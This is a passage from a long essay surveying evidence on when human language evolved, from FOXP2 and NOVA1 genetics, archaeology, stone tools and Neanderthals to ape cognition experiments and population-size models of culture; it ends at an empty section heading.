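In 2001 geneticists traced a speech disorder in a large family to a gene called FOXP2, which regulates other genes. As Fisher (2019) recounts, fifteen relatives over three generations had trouble making the rapid mouth movements of fluent speech, and trouble producing and understanding language. All fifteen had a mutation in one of their two copies of the gene.

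A year later, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They also examined parts of the gene in 20 people and found signs of a selective sweep, in which natural selection spreads a useful variant, along with the DNA around it, through a whole population. They dated the sweep to the past 200,000 years. This looked like the genetic change behind language, at about the right time to explain what was special about *Homo sapiens*.

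Then Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Derived FOXP2 Variant of Modern Humans Was Shared with Neandertals*, reported that two Neanderthals from El Sidrón in Spain had both changes. They thought it unlikely that the variant had passed between the species through interbreeding. It could also have been present in the common ancestor and come under selection only later, in modern humans. They favoured a third explanation, that the sweep began before the two lines separated, but the genetic pattern in living people looked too recent for such an old sweep.

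Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, found a simpler solution, that the recent sweep had never happened. Enard's team had used a standard test that compares the number of places in the gene where people in the sample differ with how much two typical people differ. A sweep removes older genetic variety, so the differences that arise afterwards are rare. Each rare difference adds to the number of variable places but hardly affects the comparison of two typical people, so the test gives a strongly negative score.

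A sample that mixes people with different histories can produce the same pattern. Atkinson and colleagues pooled people from around the world in about the same proportions as the 2002 study, with roughly three quarters of them non-African. FOXP2 scored −1.31, among the lowest 5 per cent of comparable stretches of DNA, as it had in 2002. But the score was −0.57 for Africans alone and about −0.66 for everyone else, both ordinary for their group. A test of whether selection acted on the gene more than 200,000 years ago was inconclusive.

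So we cannot date language from FOXP2. One of the gene's two human changes also evolved independently in some carnivores and bats, according to *FOXP2*, so this change cannot explain language by itself. The family's mutation is not one of the two changes. It shows that people need a working FOXP2 gene to speak normally, but it is no evidence that a change in the gene first made speech possible.

### NOVA1 and older changes

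A gene called NOVA1 looks like a better candidate for a recent change because Neanderthals and Denisovans lack its modern form. The gene helps nerve cells edit the genetic messages they use to build proteins. The modern protein differs from the older one in one amino acid, and all but six of 650,058 human DNA sequences have the modern form. Those sequences are anonymous, so nobody can check whether the people with the older form have trouble speaking.

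Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, gave mice the modern human form of NOVA1. The mice developed normally and called about as often as ordinary mice, but their calls changed. When the researchers took pups from their mothers, a larger share of the pups' calls with jumps in pitch were high. Adult males courting females varied the pitch of such high calls more than ordinary males did. Mothers showed no preference when the team played recordings of both kinds of pup from loudspeakers in two rooms, so other mice may not notice these changes.

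The experiment shows that the change can affect a mammal's voice, but it has little bearing on words or grammar, because mice have neither. Experiments on small clumps of human brain tissue have given conflicting results about whether the change does anything there. Tajima and colleagues estimate that the change raised reproductive success by only about 0.08 per cent, and the statistical evidence for any advantage is modest. A mutation with such a small advantage would take hundreds of thousands of years to spread from one person to everybody, which makes it a poor candidate for the cause of a sudden change.

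Other genetic evidence suggests older origins. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, 2026) examines parts of the genome that changed unusually fast after the human line split from that of chimpanzees but before it split from that of Neanderthals. These parts make up less than 0.1 per cent of human DNA. Yet among 350 children, variants in them accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in how well the children repeated sentences, slightly more than the variants measured in the rest of the genome did. Much larger samples also showed links with language, but these were mostly weak.

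This does not date language directly, because variants that make some people today slightly better at language are not the changes that all humans share. A second test comes closer by looking at rare mutations that return a position in these regions to its state in the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. People with more of these reversals were more likely to have a language disorder, but no more likely to have an intellectual disability or to have walked late. If the result holds, some of the genetic basis for language is more than 600,000 years old.

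### The first split among living populations

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use the fact that every living population has language to work out a latest date for the capacity:

1. The deepest split among living people separates the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's.
2. If the capacity for language had evolved after that split, some population should now lack language or have something fundamentally different.
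3. No population does, so the capacity already existed when the split occurred.

To date the split, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. Nine used whole genomes, three used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, and three used mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to their children. The studies' upper estimates ranged from 110,000 to 210,000 years ago, and their lower estimates from 53,000 to 178,000. The medians for each type of data were closer together, at about 135,000 years for whole genomes, 138,000 for the Y chromosome and 110,000 for mitochondrial DNA. They settled on 135,000 years, give or take 20,000. Carina Schlebusch and colleagues, whose 2017 study is not among the 15, used ancient southern African DNA and put the split at 260,000 to 350,000 years ago, which would make the capacity for language much older.

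The argument assumes that all living people inherited one capacity from before the split and that none of it crossed between the groups afterwards. But a split between populations is rarely complete. Suppose that a mutation useful for language arose in one group of 10,000 people after the split and gave its carriers a 10 per cent advantage. It would take about 200 generations to spread through that group. If one person then moved to the other group every ten generations, the mutation would take about 30 generations to become established there, and another 200 to spread. In total, this would take roughly 11,000 years. With an advantage of one per cent, it would take about 100,000 years.

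All human groups could therefore have language today even if genetic changes behind it happened well after the first split, provided the groups stayed in occasional contact. Parts of grammar that people developed through learning could have spread even faster. Still, the simpler explanation is that the capacity existed before the split, and there is good evidence that the groups' common ancestors had at least most of it. The argument doesn't set an earliest date for the capacity, because a much older one would have left the same pattern.

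### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

Zhu's explanation relies on behavioural modernity, which archaeologists long dated to about 50,000 years ago. Richard Klein, a Stanford archaeologist, is the best-known defender of a sudden change at that time. People with modern skeletons had lived in Africa for much longer, but in Klein's view they behaved much like Neanderthals. Then art, ornaments and specialised bone tools quickly became common, and people spread across the world. Klein proposed that a mutation had reorganised the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. Fossils cannot confirm or refute this, because the mutation need not have changed the brain's size or the skull's shape.

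Much of this evidence came from Europe, where modern humans arrived late and archaeologists have done the most digging. *Q&A: What is human language, when did it evolve and why should we care?* raises a further problem. People had left Africa by around 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a capacity that evolved 40,000 or 50,000 years ago could have reached all their descendants. It could have spread through contact, as in the example of the two groups, but only if people kept mixing over enormous distances.

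Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks made the main archaeological case against Klein in 2000, in *The revolution that wasn't*. They showed that most items on the usual list of modern behaviours, including blades, bone tools, fishing, pigments and long-distance exchange, appear in Africa tens of thousands of years before they do in Europe. The items also appear at different times and in different places, so McBrearty and Brooks argued that people had assembled modern behaviour gradually.

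Discoveries since then have pushed several dates back:

| Behaviour | Early example | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and using pigment | Olorgesailie, Kenya | 300,000 years |
| Using pigment habitually | Many African sites | 160,000 years |
| Wearing shell beads | Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | At least 142,000 years |
| Engraving regular patterns | Ochre from Blombos Cave, South Africa | 77,000 years |
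| Making cave art | Hand stencil on Muna, near Sulawesi, Indonesia | At least 67,800 years |

All of these predate Klein's revolution. Cave art may be older still, because the age announced in 2026 for the Indonesian stencil is that of a mineral crust that formed on top of it.

Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will re-examined the African record in 2023 and found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviour appeared. They also rejected a steady accumulation across the continent. Innovations appeared in some regions but not others, lasted for different lengths of time and sometimes disappeared. Scerri and Will think that people with similar minds behaved differently depending on circumstances such as the size of their population and how well their groups were connected.

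Miyagawa and colleagues accept that these behaviours appeared sporadically early on, but argue that they became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, and that language was the trigger. They suggest that language could have reorganised people's behaviour during the 35,000 years between the first population split and this change. But the split gives only the latest date for the capacity for language, so the real delay could be ten times as long. Riny Huybregts has proposed that language was at first purely internal and was used to communicate only later. This would explain a delay of any length, which makes it hard to test.

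Nobody doubts that the first people in Australia had language. But in 2005 Adam Brumm and Mark Moore found that the Australian archaeological record resembles the much older record of Africa and Europe. In both, symbolic objects are rare and scattered at first and more common later. A shortage of ornaments and art is therefore weak evidence that people could not talk.

### Stone tools

Stone survives far better than beads or paint, so stone tools provide a longer record. Paige and Perreault broke toolmaking methods down into steps, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking it, and compared 62 methods from 57 sites (*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, 2024). Their baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture came from chimpanzees and other primates, inexperienced people and random flaking (ASU News, *ASU study points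 to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024).

Until 1.8 million years ago, stone toolmaking methods took two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years, the maximum rose to seven, not far above the baseline. After about 600,000 years ago, the maximum reached 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around this time, possibly before modern humans and Neanderthals separated.

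This is the closest the record comes to a visible step, and it comes 550,000 years before Klein's revolution. But 62 methods spread over 3.3 million years are too few to show whether the step took 1,000 years or 200,000. The maximum also depends on a few exceptional finds, and people kept making simple tools.

It is also uncertain whether the more complex methods required language. Some toolmakers in this period fixed stone points to wooden handles with adhesives they had to prepare. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, experiments with modern people suggest that such techniques are very hard to learn just by watching. That is good evidence for teaching, but a teacher can demonstrate a movement, slow it down or correct a pupil's grip without using sentences. *The mystery of language evolution* goes further, arguing that we can infer nothing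 about syntax or meaning from stone tools alone. It gives more weight to the pace of innovation, which stayed sporadic until very recently.

The oldest tools show how long knowledge can last without improving much. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between early African sites large enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the basic skill. Either toolmakers copied one another reliably enough to preserve simple techniques for hundreds of thousands of years, or the techniques were easy enough to reinvent before a gap could show. The survival of the techniques would not be a sign of language in either case.

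### Did Neanderthals talk?

Dediu and Levinson argue in *On the antiquity of language* (2013) that something like modern speech and language is about half a million years old and that Neanderthals shared it. They combine evidence from linguistics, genetics, fossils and archaeology, none of which would be enough alone. Neanderthals had a modern-looking hyoid bone and the human form of the FOXP2 gene. They glued composite tools together with tar made by heating birch bark, and some buried their dead. If Neanderthals and modern humans both had all the visible requirements for speech, the simplest explanation is that both inherited speech from a common ancestor.

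Robert Berwick, Marc Hauser and Ian Tattersall replied the same year that this was a "just-so story". They argued that the shared features concern speech, hearing or general intelligence, while the distinctive part of language is syntax, which none of the evidence reveals. On the view that syntax came from Merge, Neanderthals might have had all the vocal abilities needed for speech and still lacked grammar.

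Genetic differences also leave room for doubt. Fisher notes that FOXP2 lies in one of the largest stretches of the genome where living people have almost no DNA from Neanderthals or other archaic hominins, although our ancestors interbred with them. Natural selection may have removed Neanderthal DNA there because it harmed the people who inherited it. But the stretch contains other genes, and nobody yet knows what the absence means. *The cost of language* describes a comparison of chemical marks on ancient DNA that found a pattern unique to modern humans in genes connected with the face and voice. Archaic hominins might therefore have had different voices from ours, but that wouldn't mean they couldn't talk.

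Neanderthal art would be better evidence of symbols. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated paintings in three Spanish caves to at least 64,800 years ago, before modern humans are known to have reached Spain. Other specialists dispute the dates, which come from thin mineral crusts over the paint. Eagle talons from Krapina in Croatia, apparently worn as jewellery some 130,000 years ago, are harder to dispute. Such finds are rare, but comparable finds are also rare for many groups of early *Homo sapiens*.

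Neanderthals probably had learned words and some way of combining them. Their teaching of complex techniques, their anatomy and the apparent age of some language-related DNA all fit this better than the idea that they had only calls. We don't know whether they also had open-ended grammar. If they did, language did not quickly make its holders dominant.

### *Homo erectus* and the sea

The linguist Daniel Everett dates language much earlier, arguing in *How Language Began* (2017) that *Homo erectus* had it, perhaps as early as 1.9 million years ago. Part of his evidence comes from the Indonesian island of Flores, where archaeologists have found stone tools about a million years old. Even when sea levels were lowest, open water separated Flores from the Asian mainland. Everett argues that reaching the island required boats, and that building and crewing them required language. In 2025 archaeologists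 reported tools at least 1.04 million years old from Sulawesi, another island that hominins could reach only by crossing the sea.

Critics reply that the first arrivals may have been accidental. Floods and tsunamis tear loose mats of vegetation and carry animals out to sea. Rodents reached Flores, and so did *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants that probably swam. After the 2004 tsunami, ships rescued people who had survived for days on floating trees. A lasting population needs more than one or two castaways, but over hundreds of thousands of years several groups could have washed ashore.

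The later evolution of the hominins on Flores also counts against regular voyages. They became *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, and fossils show that they were already small by 700,000 years ago. Animals often change size in this way when they are isolated on islands. If the hominins' relatives had been able to sail to Flores at will, the population would probably not have stayed so separate.

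The rest of the evidence for language in *Homo erectus* is thin. Someone on Java scratched a zigzag into a mussel shell about half a million years ago, but a single pattern may not have meant anything. The species spread from Africa to Java, but macaques did too, without language. Everett also uses a broader definition of language than most linguists do. He thinks *Homo erectus* put symbols in a simple linear order, without phrases inside phrases, and other linguists would call much of this protolanguage. It is much more plausible that *Homo erectus* had some learned symbols than that it used spoken commands to sail.

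### The range of dates

| Proposed date | Proposal | Main evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.9 million years ago | Everett: language in *Homo erectus* | Tools on islands, wide range | Hominins crossed the sea on purpose and needed language to do it |
| 600,000 | Paige and Perreault: cumulative culture, not language itself | Stone tools that took many more steps | For a date for language, that such tools required it |
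| 500,000 | Dediu and Levinson: language shared with Neanderthals | Anatomy, genes, archaeology | Shared requirements for speech mean shared language |
| Within the past 200,000 | Enard and colleagues: a sweep at FOXP2 | DNA from 20 people | The signal came from selection and not from the mix of people |
| 135,000 at the latest | Miyagawa and colleagues: capacity in *Homo sapiens* | First split among living populations | No part of the capacity spread between groups later |
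| 80,000 | Berwick and Chomsky: Merge | Symbolic objects, uniform capacity today | Symbolic objects appear soon after grammar |
| 50,000 | Klein: change in the brain | Spread of art and ornaments | A change in behaviour reflects a change in biology |

The proposed dates for language differ by a factor of nearly forty, partly because Everett and Chomsky define language differently. Some of the dates also don't conflict, since a capacity that existed by 135,000 years ago could easily have existed half a million years ago.

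Even so, the range of proposed dates for language counts against a sudden change visible in the archaeological record. If language had quickly transformed human behavior, tools, pigments, ornaments and art should have changed at about the same time, and the proposed dates should cluster around then. Instead, complex toolmaking, habitual use of pigment and the oldest known cave art are separated by hundreds of thousands of years.

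The evidence against a sharp threshold in the benefit of language is weaker. A change that took 20,000 years would fit within the margin of error for the date of the population split, and archaeologists could easily miss it among the few sites from 600,000 years ago. Better planning, wider alliances and more reliable knowledge of plants could have greatly improved survival without leaving archaeological traces. A group just past the threshold may also need tens of thousands of years to gain a visible advantage. It is therefore still possible that language was a threshold in human prehistory, but the record provides no independent reason to believe it was.

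## Is language what separates human minds from animal minds?

Psychologists can directly compare the minds of living species, but not those of extinct hominins. This comparison bears on Zhu's assumption that people without language would be hardly cleverer than chimpanzees, crows or dolphins. If that is true, language should account for most of the difference between human minds and theirs. In rival explanations, the decisive difference is learning from others, general mental capacity, or the ability to reason about relations.

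### Two-year-olds and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward while someone moved the cup that hid it, and six concerned the social world, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes on both kinds.

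| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Physical average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| Social average | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that much of the rest of human intelligence develops from those skills. But the averages combine very different results. In the physical tasks, 74 per cent of chimpanzees used a stick to get a reward, compared with 23 per cent of children, while children were much better at working out from a noise which cup held the reward. In the social tasks, much of the gap comes from only three trials, in which an experimenter showed how to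 solve a problem. Without them, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20.

A human ran every test, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The researchers reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that this affected the results. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict social scores in any of the three species. This addresses the concern that the apes were nervous, but an ape can be relaxed around people and still find their gestures hard to read. Dogs, bred to live with people, outperform chimpanzees on social tasks, so familiarity with human signals may explain part of the gap.

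The battery can't separate the effects of social learning from those of language either, because the children had been talking for about a year. But they were still no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about space and quantities, so any general boost that language gives to individual intelligence must come later or be fairly narrow.

### Can other animals build on what they learn?

Copying matters most when it passes on something the learner could not have invented. Some researchers think apes never copy in this way. In their view, each chimpanzee that cracks nuts has reinvented the technique, after the behaviour of others drew its attention to the right stones and nuts.

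van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. In three months, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned the skill, and those that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner.

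The chimpanzees learned slowly and unevenly. Rachel succeeded after seeing the task done nine times, while Maggie saw it done 289 times and never succeeded. The presence of a trained chimpanzee was not the only change in the second phase, because the researchers had also moved the box and a person now supplied the peanuts. The researchers leave open whether the learners copied the actions or learned something simpler, such as that the ball mattered.

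Alice Bridges and colleagues published a similar result for bumblebees in the same month. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. No bee in the untrained colonies solved this puzzle in up to 24 days. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step. But 5 of 15 bees that then foraged beside a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward. Bumblebee colonies usually last less than a year, so a later generation has little chance to add a third step.

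Chimpanzees live long enough to build on one another's techniques, but often don't. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013), in *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, report that some chimpanzees learned from a group member a more efficient way to get juice with a tube. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, however, most chimpanzees that saw a better method kept using a laborious one that still worked, and switched only when the researchers made it much less efficient.

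Wild chimpanzees in different places crack nuts and extract honey and termites in different ways. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch sees these techniques as local additions to a shared repertoire, and therefore as cumulative culture. But nobody recorded the additions as they happened, so researchers have to infer them from present differences.

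Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. They argued that animal traditions can also accumulate improvements but soon reach a limit, while people can keep adding to theirs. They suggested that this depends on the ability to plan long sequences of actions with goals inside larger goals. In the invented band of toolmakers, this was the difference between knowledge that levels off and knowledge that keeps growing. Language might let a species keep adding knowledge beyond that limit, but a better memory for sequences might do the same.

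### More capacity of an ordinary kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argued in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that no special mental skill separates humans from other primates. They attribute the difference to information capacity, the amount of information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention in a given time. On their account, language, tool use and social reasoning all improved because they draw on this capacity.

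Part of their evidence comes from tasks where a talent for grammar or social life should not help. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent correct, and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed about 200, and six-year-olds needed fewer than 100.

They also explain how a small increase in capacity could change what a mind can learn. An animal that can keep only three items in mind may register the sequence ABA, but it cannot notice that AB repeats, because that takes four items, ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that looks for rules shorter than the sequences they describe. When the model could remember fewer than about four items, a rule was generally no shorter than the sequence, so the model could only memorise. With a longer memory, it could find patterns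 and extend them. This would be a genuinely sharp threshold, but it would be in memory, and language would be one of its results.

But children who learn quickly can also talk, and may be describing the rule to themselves. The gap between humans and other animals is smaller on some tasks that are harder to put into words. In a test of repeating a sequence of locations, baboons did reliably better than chance with three or four items and people with up to six. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, reviewed experiments on general abilities such as working memory and self-control and found little evidence that humans are vastly superior. If the human advantage in capacity is modest, the theory depends heavily on small differences having large effects. The model illustrates how this could happen but does not demonstrate it in any animal.

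Neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may be a physical basis for this capacity. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. By this method, the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, while she estimates about 6 to 9 billion for great apes. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has fewer than 6 billion.

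Whales are a possible exception. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. They counted cells in thin slices and scaled up, and Herculano-Houzel objects that they sampled too little tissue. She expects whales to have far fewer neurons than humans, but she is extrapolating from counts in hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales, so both estimates are uncertain. If the pilot whale estimate is roughly right, having many cortical neurons is not enough for a humanlike mind, though it might still be necessary.

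### Reasoning about relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a deeper difference between human and animal minds in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They thought other animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but only humans reason about the roles things play in a relation. A person can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, even though the two pairs look different. Penn and his co-authors doubted that language was the source of this ability.

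A common test shows an animal a pair of identical shapes, AA, and asks it to choose between BB and CD. To choose BB for the right reason, the animal has to recognize that the shapes in BB have the same relation to each other as the shapes in AA. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees can pass such tests after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and that crows and their relatives can pass some of them. Children under about four often fail unless someone gives them a word for the relation.

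But Penn's team had pointed out that AA and BB both contain less variety than CD, so an animal could match them by amount of variety without comparing any relations. The crows may be doing this. The children's failures do not refute the thesis either, since an ability that only humans have could take years to develop. The labels are more informative, because they help both children and chimpanzees. Some of the apparent difference in reasoning between humans and other animals may therefore come from humans having symbols.

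### Is any one ability enough?

Laland and Seed compared the main candidates and found that other animals have some form of nearly all of them:

| Ability | What some other animals do | What children do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scrub-jays store food in a room where they expect to find none the next morning | From about three, they prepare for two possible outcomes at once |
| Using tools | Chimpanzees use about 20 types | They copy the use of tools whose workings they can't see |
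| Reasoning about causes | Apes and crows learn to keep food out of a trap | They adapt when the trap changes position and no longer matters |
| Understanding others | Chimpanzees distinguish a person who can't give them food from one who won't | From about four, they understand that someone can hold a false belief |
| Communication | Taught apes and parrots learn many symbols | They speak in varied grammatical sentences by the age of two |

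Children are less impressive when they have to invent tools themselves. Most cannot bend a wire into a hook to retrieve something until they are eight or nine, though a crow has done it. Children's advantage over other animals in using tools comes largely from watching people who already know what to do.

Laland and Seed conclude that no ability found only in humans explains human intelligence by itself. Abilities strengthen one another as a child grows, and have done so over history and evolution. For example, sharing attention with an adult helps a child learn words, and words help the child combine knowledge of objects with knowledge of actions. They allow that language "could have been" a game changer for this reason.

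The idea that many abilities help one another fits the evidence better than any single difference does, partly because almost any result is compatible with it. It does show that asking which ability made humans special may be a mistake, like asking whether length or width makes a field large. It would be easier to find out how much worse people do when they have the other human abilities but cannot use language.

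### What speech adds to teaching

Morgan, Laland and several colleagues put that question to 184 adults in 2015. The participants learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone, as toolmakers did 2.5 million years ago, and each learner then became the teacher of the next. The chains differed in what teachers could do:

1. Learners saw only the finished flakes.
2. Learners could also watch the teacher make them.
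3. Teachers could help directly, for instance by slowing down or adjusting the learner's grip.
4. Teachers could also use gestures.
5. Teachers could also speak.

People learning to make stone flakes did not do clearly better by watching someone make them than by seeing only the finished flakes. Teaching improved their results, and speech helped most. Morgan's team inferred that the value of stone tools could have favoured the evolution of teaching and then of language. If the first toolmakers learned mostly by watching, that might explain why their tools changed so little for some 700,000 years.

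The experiment is good evidence that speech speeds up teaching, but weaker evidence about what early hominins needed. Participants had only a few minutes to learn, while an apprentice could watch for years. They were also adults who had spoken all their lives, so even when forbidden to talk, they differed from hominins without language. In 1997, Katsuhiko Ohnuma and colleagues taught Japanese students a harder technique that Neanderthals used, and found that silent demonstration worked about as well as spoken instruction. Speech may therefore matter more when time is short than when a technique is difficult.

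In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a three-stage puzzle box in which each stage built on the one before. According to Laland and Seed, only the children showed cumulative learning, and their success was associated with imitation, teaching and spoken instruction. Because these occurred together, the experiment points to teaching as a whole and does not show how much speech alone contributed.

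Toolmaking experiments may also understate the value of language, because a teacher can show how to hold a stone. It is much harder to show someone, without words, which plant will be poisonous next season or what happened to the last people who crossed a certain river. Rules about marriage, trade and shared property also depend on words. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on this kind of knowledge, though language should make the most difference there.

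### Thinking without words

Zhu also says language lets individuals think arbitrarily complex thoughts. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a 2024 paper by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, argues against this. Its main evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language after brain damage. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, play chess and work out what another person believes.

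Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Areas that respond strongly when someone reads or listens to sentences show little activity during sums, logic puzzles and memory tests. Fedorenko and her co-authors add that languages look well designed for communication. For instance, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and follow.

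The reasoning of people with aphasia is strong evidence that adults do not need language while they reason. It is weaker evidence about how adults came to reason so well, because people with aphasia usually spent decades using language before they lost it. Language may have helped them develop the reasoning abilities they kept.

Studies of deaf people in Nicaragua provide some evidence about growing up with less language. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported that adult homesigners, who had no conventional words for numbers, could not reliably match sets of more than three objects, even though they lived in a society that used money and they could recognise the values of notes. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults who had learned an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. These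 adults did better two years later, after learning more signs for mental states. The samples were small, and people with less language also had fewer chances to talk with others. Still, the studies suggest that language can give an individual useful concepts, such as exact numbers, which then remain available without words.

But most of those concepts came from other people. Someone who learns to count benefits from the work of the people who developed counting. The evidence therefore supports Zhu's claim about communities better than the claim about individuals. It also counts against Berwick and Chomsky's idea that grammar was first useful in private thought.

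### How many people share the knowledge

If language matters mainly because it connects minds, the number of minds should matter too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this argument in 2004, using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their tools were much simpler than those on the mainland. Older Tasmanian sites contain bone tools and fish remains, but both disappear by about 3,000 years ago. Henrich argued that Tasmanians had gradually lost skills because too few people were practising them.

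In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners improve on it by luck or insight. Let α be the usual loss of skill, β the spread of results around it, and *N* the number of people. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if *N* is greater than *e*^(α/β − 0.577). A larger population makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better. If α is 9 times β, a population needs about 4,600 people to avoid losing the skill. If better teaching lowers the ratio to 7, about 620 are enough. In this model, language and population size can partly substitute for each other, and a society near the threshold can cross it without any change in people's brains.

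Adam Powell and colleagues extended the model in 2009 to groups linked by migration. They argued that denser and better connected populations could explain why ornaments and elaborate tools appeared at different times in different regions. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing equipment in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The Trobriand Islands were an exception to the pattern, with more people than Yap but fewer than half as many kinds of tool.

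Critics dispute both the Tasmanian story and the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that simple tools may have suited the island, where people could live on shellfish, seals and land animals without much risk of hunger. Giving up fishing might have been sensible. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in traditional societies often learn crafts from their parents, not from the best practitioner. If children can learn only from their parents, a larger population does not give them a better teacher, and Henrich's effect largely disappears. Vaesen's team also noted that among hunter-gatherers, the variety and complexity of tools often follow environmental risk more closely than population size.

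These are serious objections to treating population size as a general explanation of technology. The Tasmanian case is relevant even if Read is right about the causes, because Tasmanians had fully developed languages for thousands of years during which their tools did not become steadily more complex.

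## How did humans become dominant, and how long after language?

Humans became dominant in stages over more than 50,000 years. People spread beyond Africa, most of the largest land animals died out, farming began, and the human population grew rapidly, roughly in that order.

### Leaving Africa more than once

*Homo sapiens* left Africa several times before establishing a lasting population elsewhere. According to *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans*, people may have reached Europe by about 210,000 years ago, south-western Asia by 177,000 and China by 100,000 to 80,000. The European date depends on part of one skull from Greece, and some specialists doubt that it belonged to *Homo sapiens*.

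These early migrants left no detectable ancestry in living people, but they left descendants among the Neanderthals. Liming Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that Neanderthals had 2.5 to 3.7 per cent modern human ancestry, from interbreeding that began more than 200,000 years ago. Living people outside Africa trace most of their ancestry to a small population that left the continent about 50,000 years ago.

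Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, looked for what had changed before this lasting migration. They compiled 479 dated layers of human occupation from African sites, all between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, and used climate simulations to reconstruct the conditions at each place and time. They compared two statistical models. In the first, people always favoured the same conditions, so their range changed only when the climate did. In the second, the conditions they could live in changed over time. Because recent sites survive better than old ones, the researchers tested the models on 100 samples with sites spread evenly through time. The model with changing conditions fitted clearly better in 91 of them.

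From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used both forests and deserts. This would have prepared them for unfamiliar habitats in Eurasia, where earlier migrants had failed. Hallett and colleagues do not attribute the change to a sudden gain in intelligence or to any one invention, because they see no innovation that spread across Africa at the right time. They caution that a wider range of habitats need not mean a larger population, though it probably brought separate groups into contact more often. If people had already had language for at least 65,000 years by then, its arrival cannot explain the change, although they may have been using it to share more knowledge over longer distances.

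The lasting migration went much further than the earlier ones. People lived in southern Europe by 46,000 years ago and had reached North America by about 16,000 years ago, or several thousand years earlier if some fossil footprints in New Mexico are dated correctly. They may have reached Australia as early as 65,000 years ago, according to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, but that is hard to reconcile with a departure from Africa 50,000 years ago, and many researchers prefer a later date. No other large wild mammal had settled in all three of Siberia, the Amazon and Australia, although lions and wolves also lived on several continents.

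### The loss of the large animals

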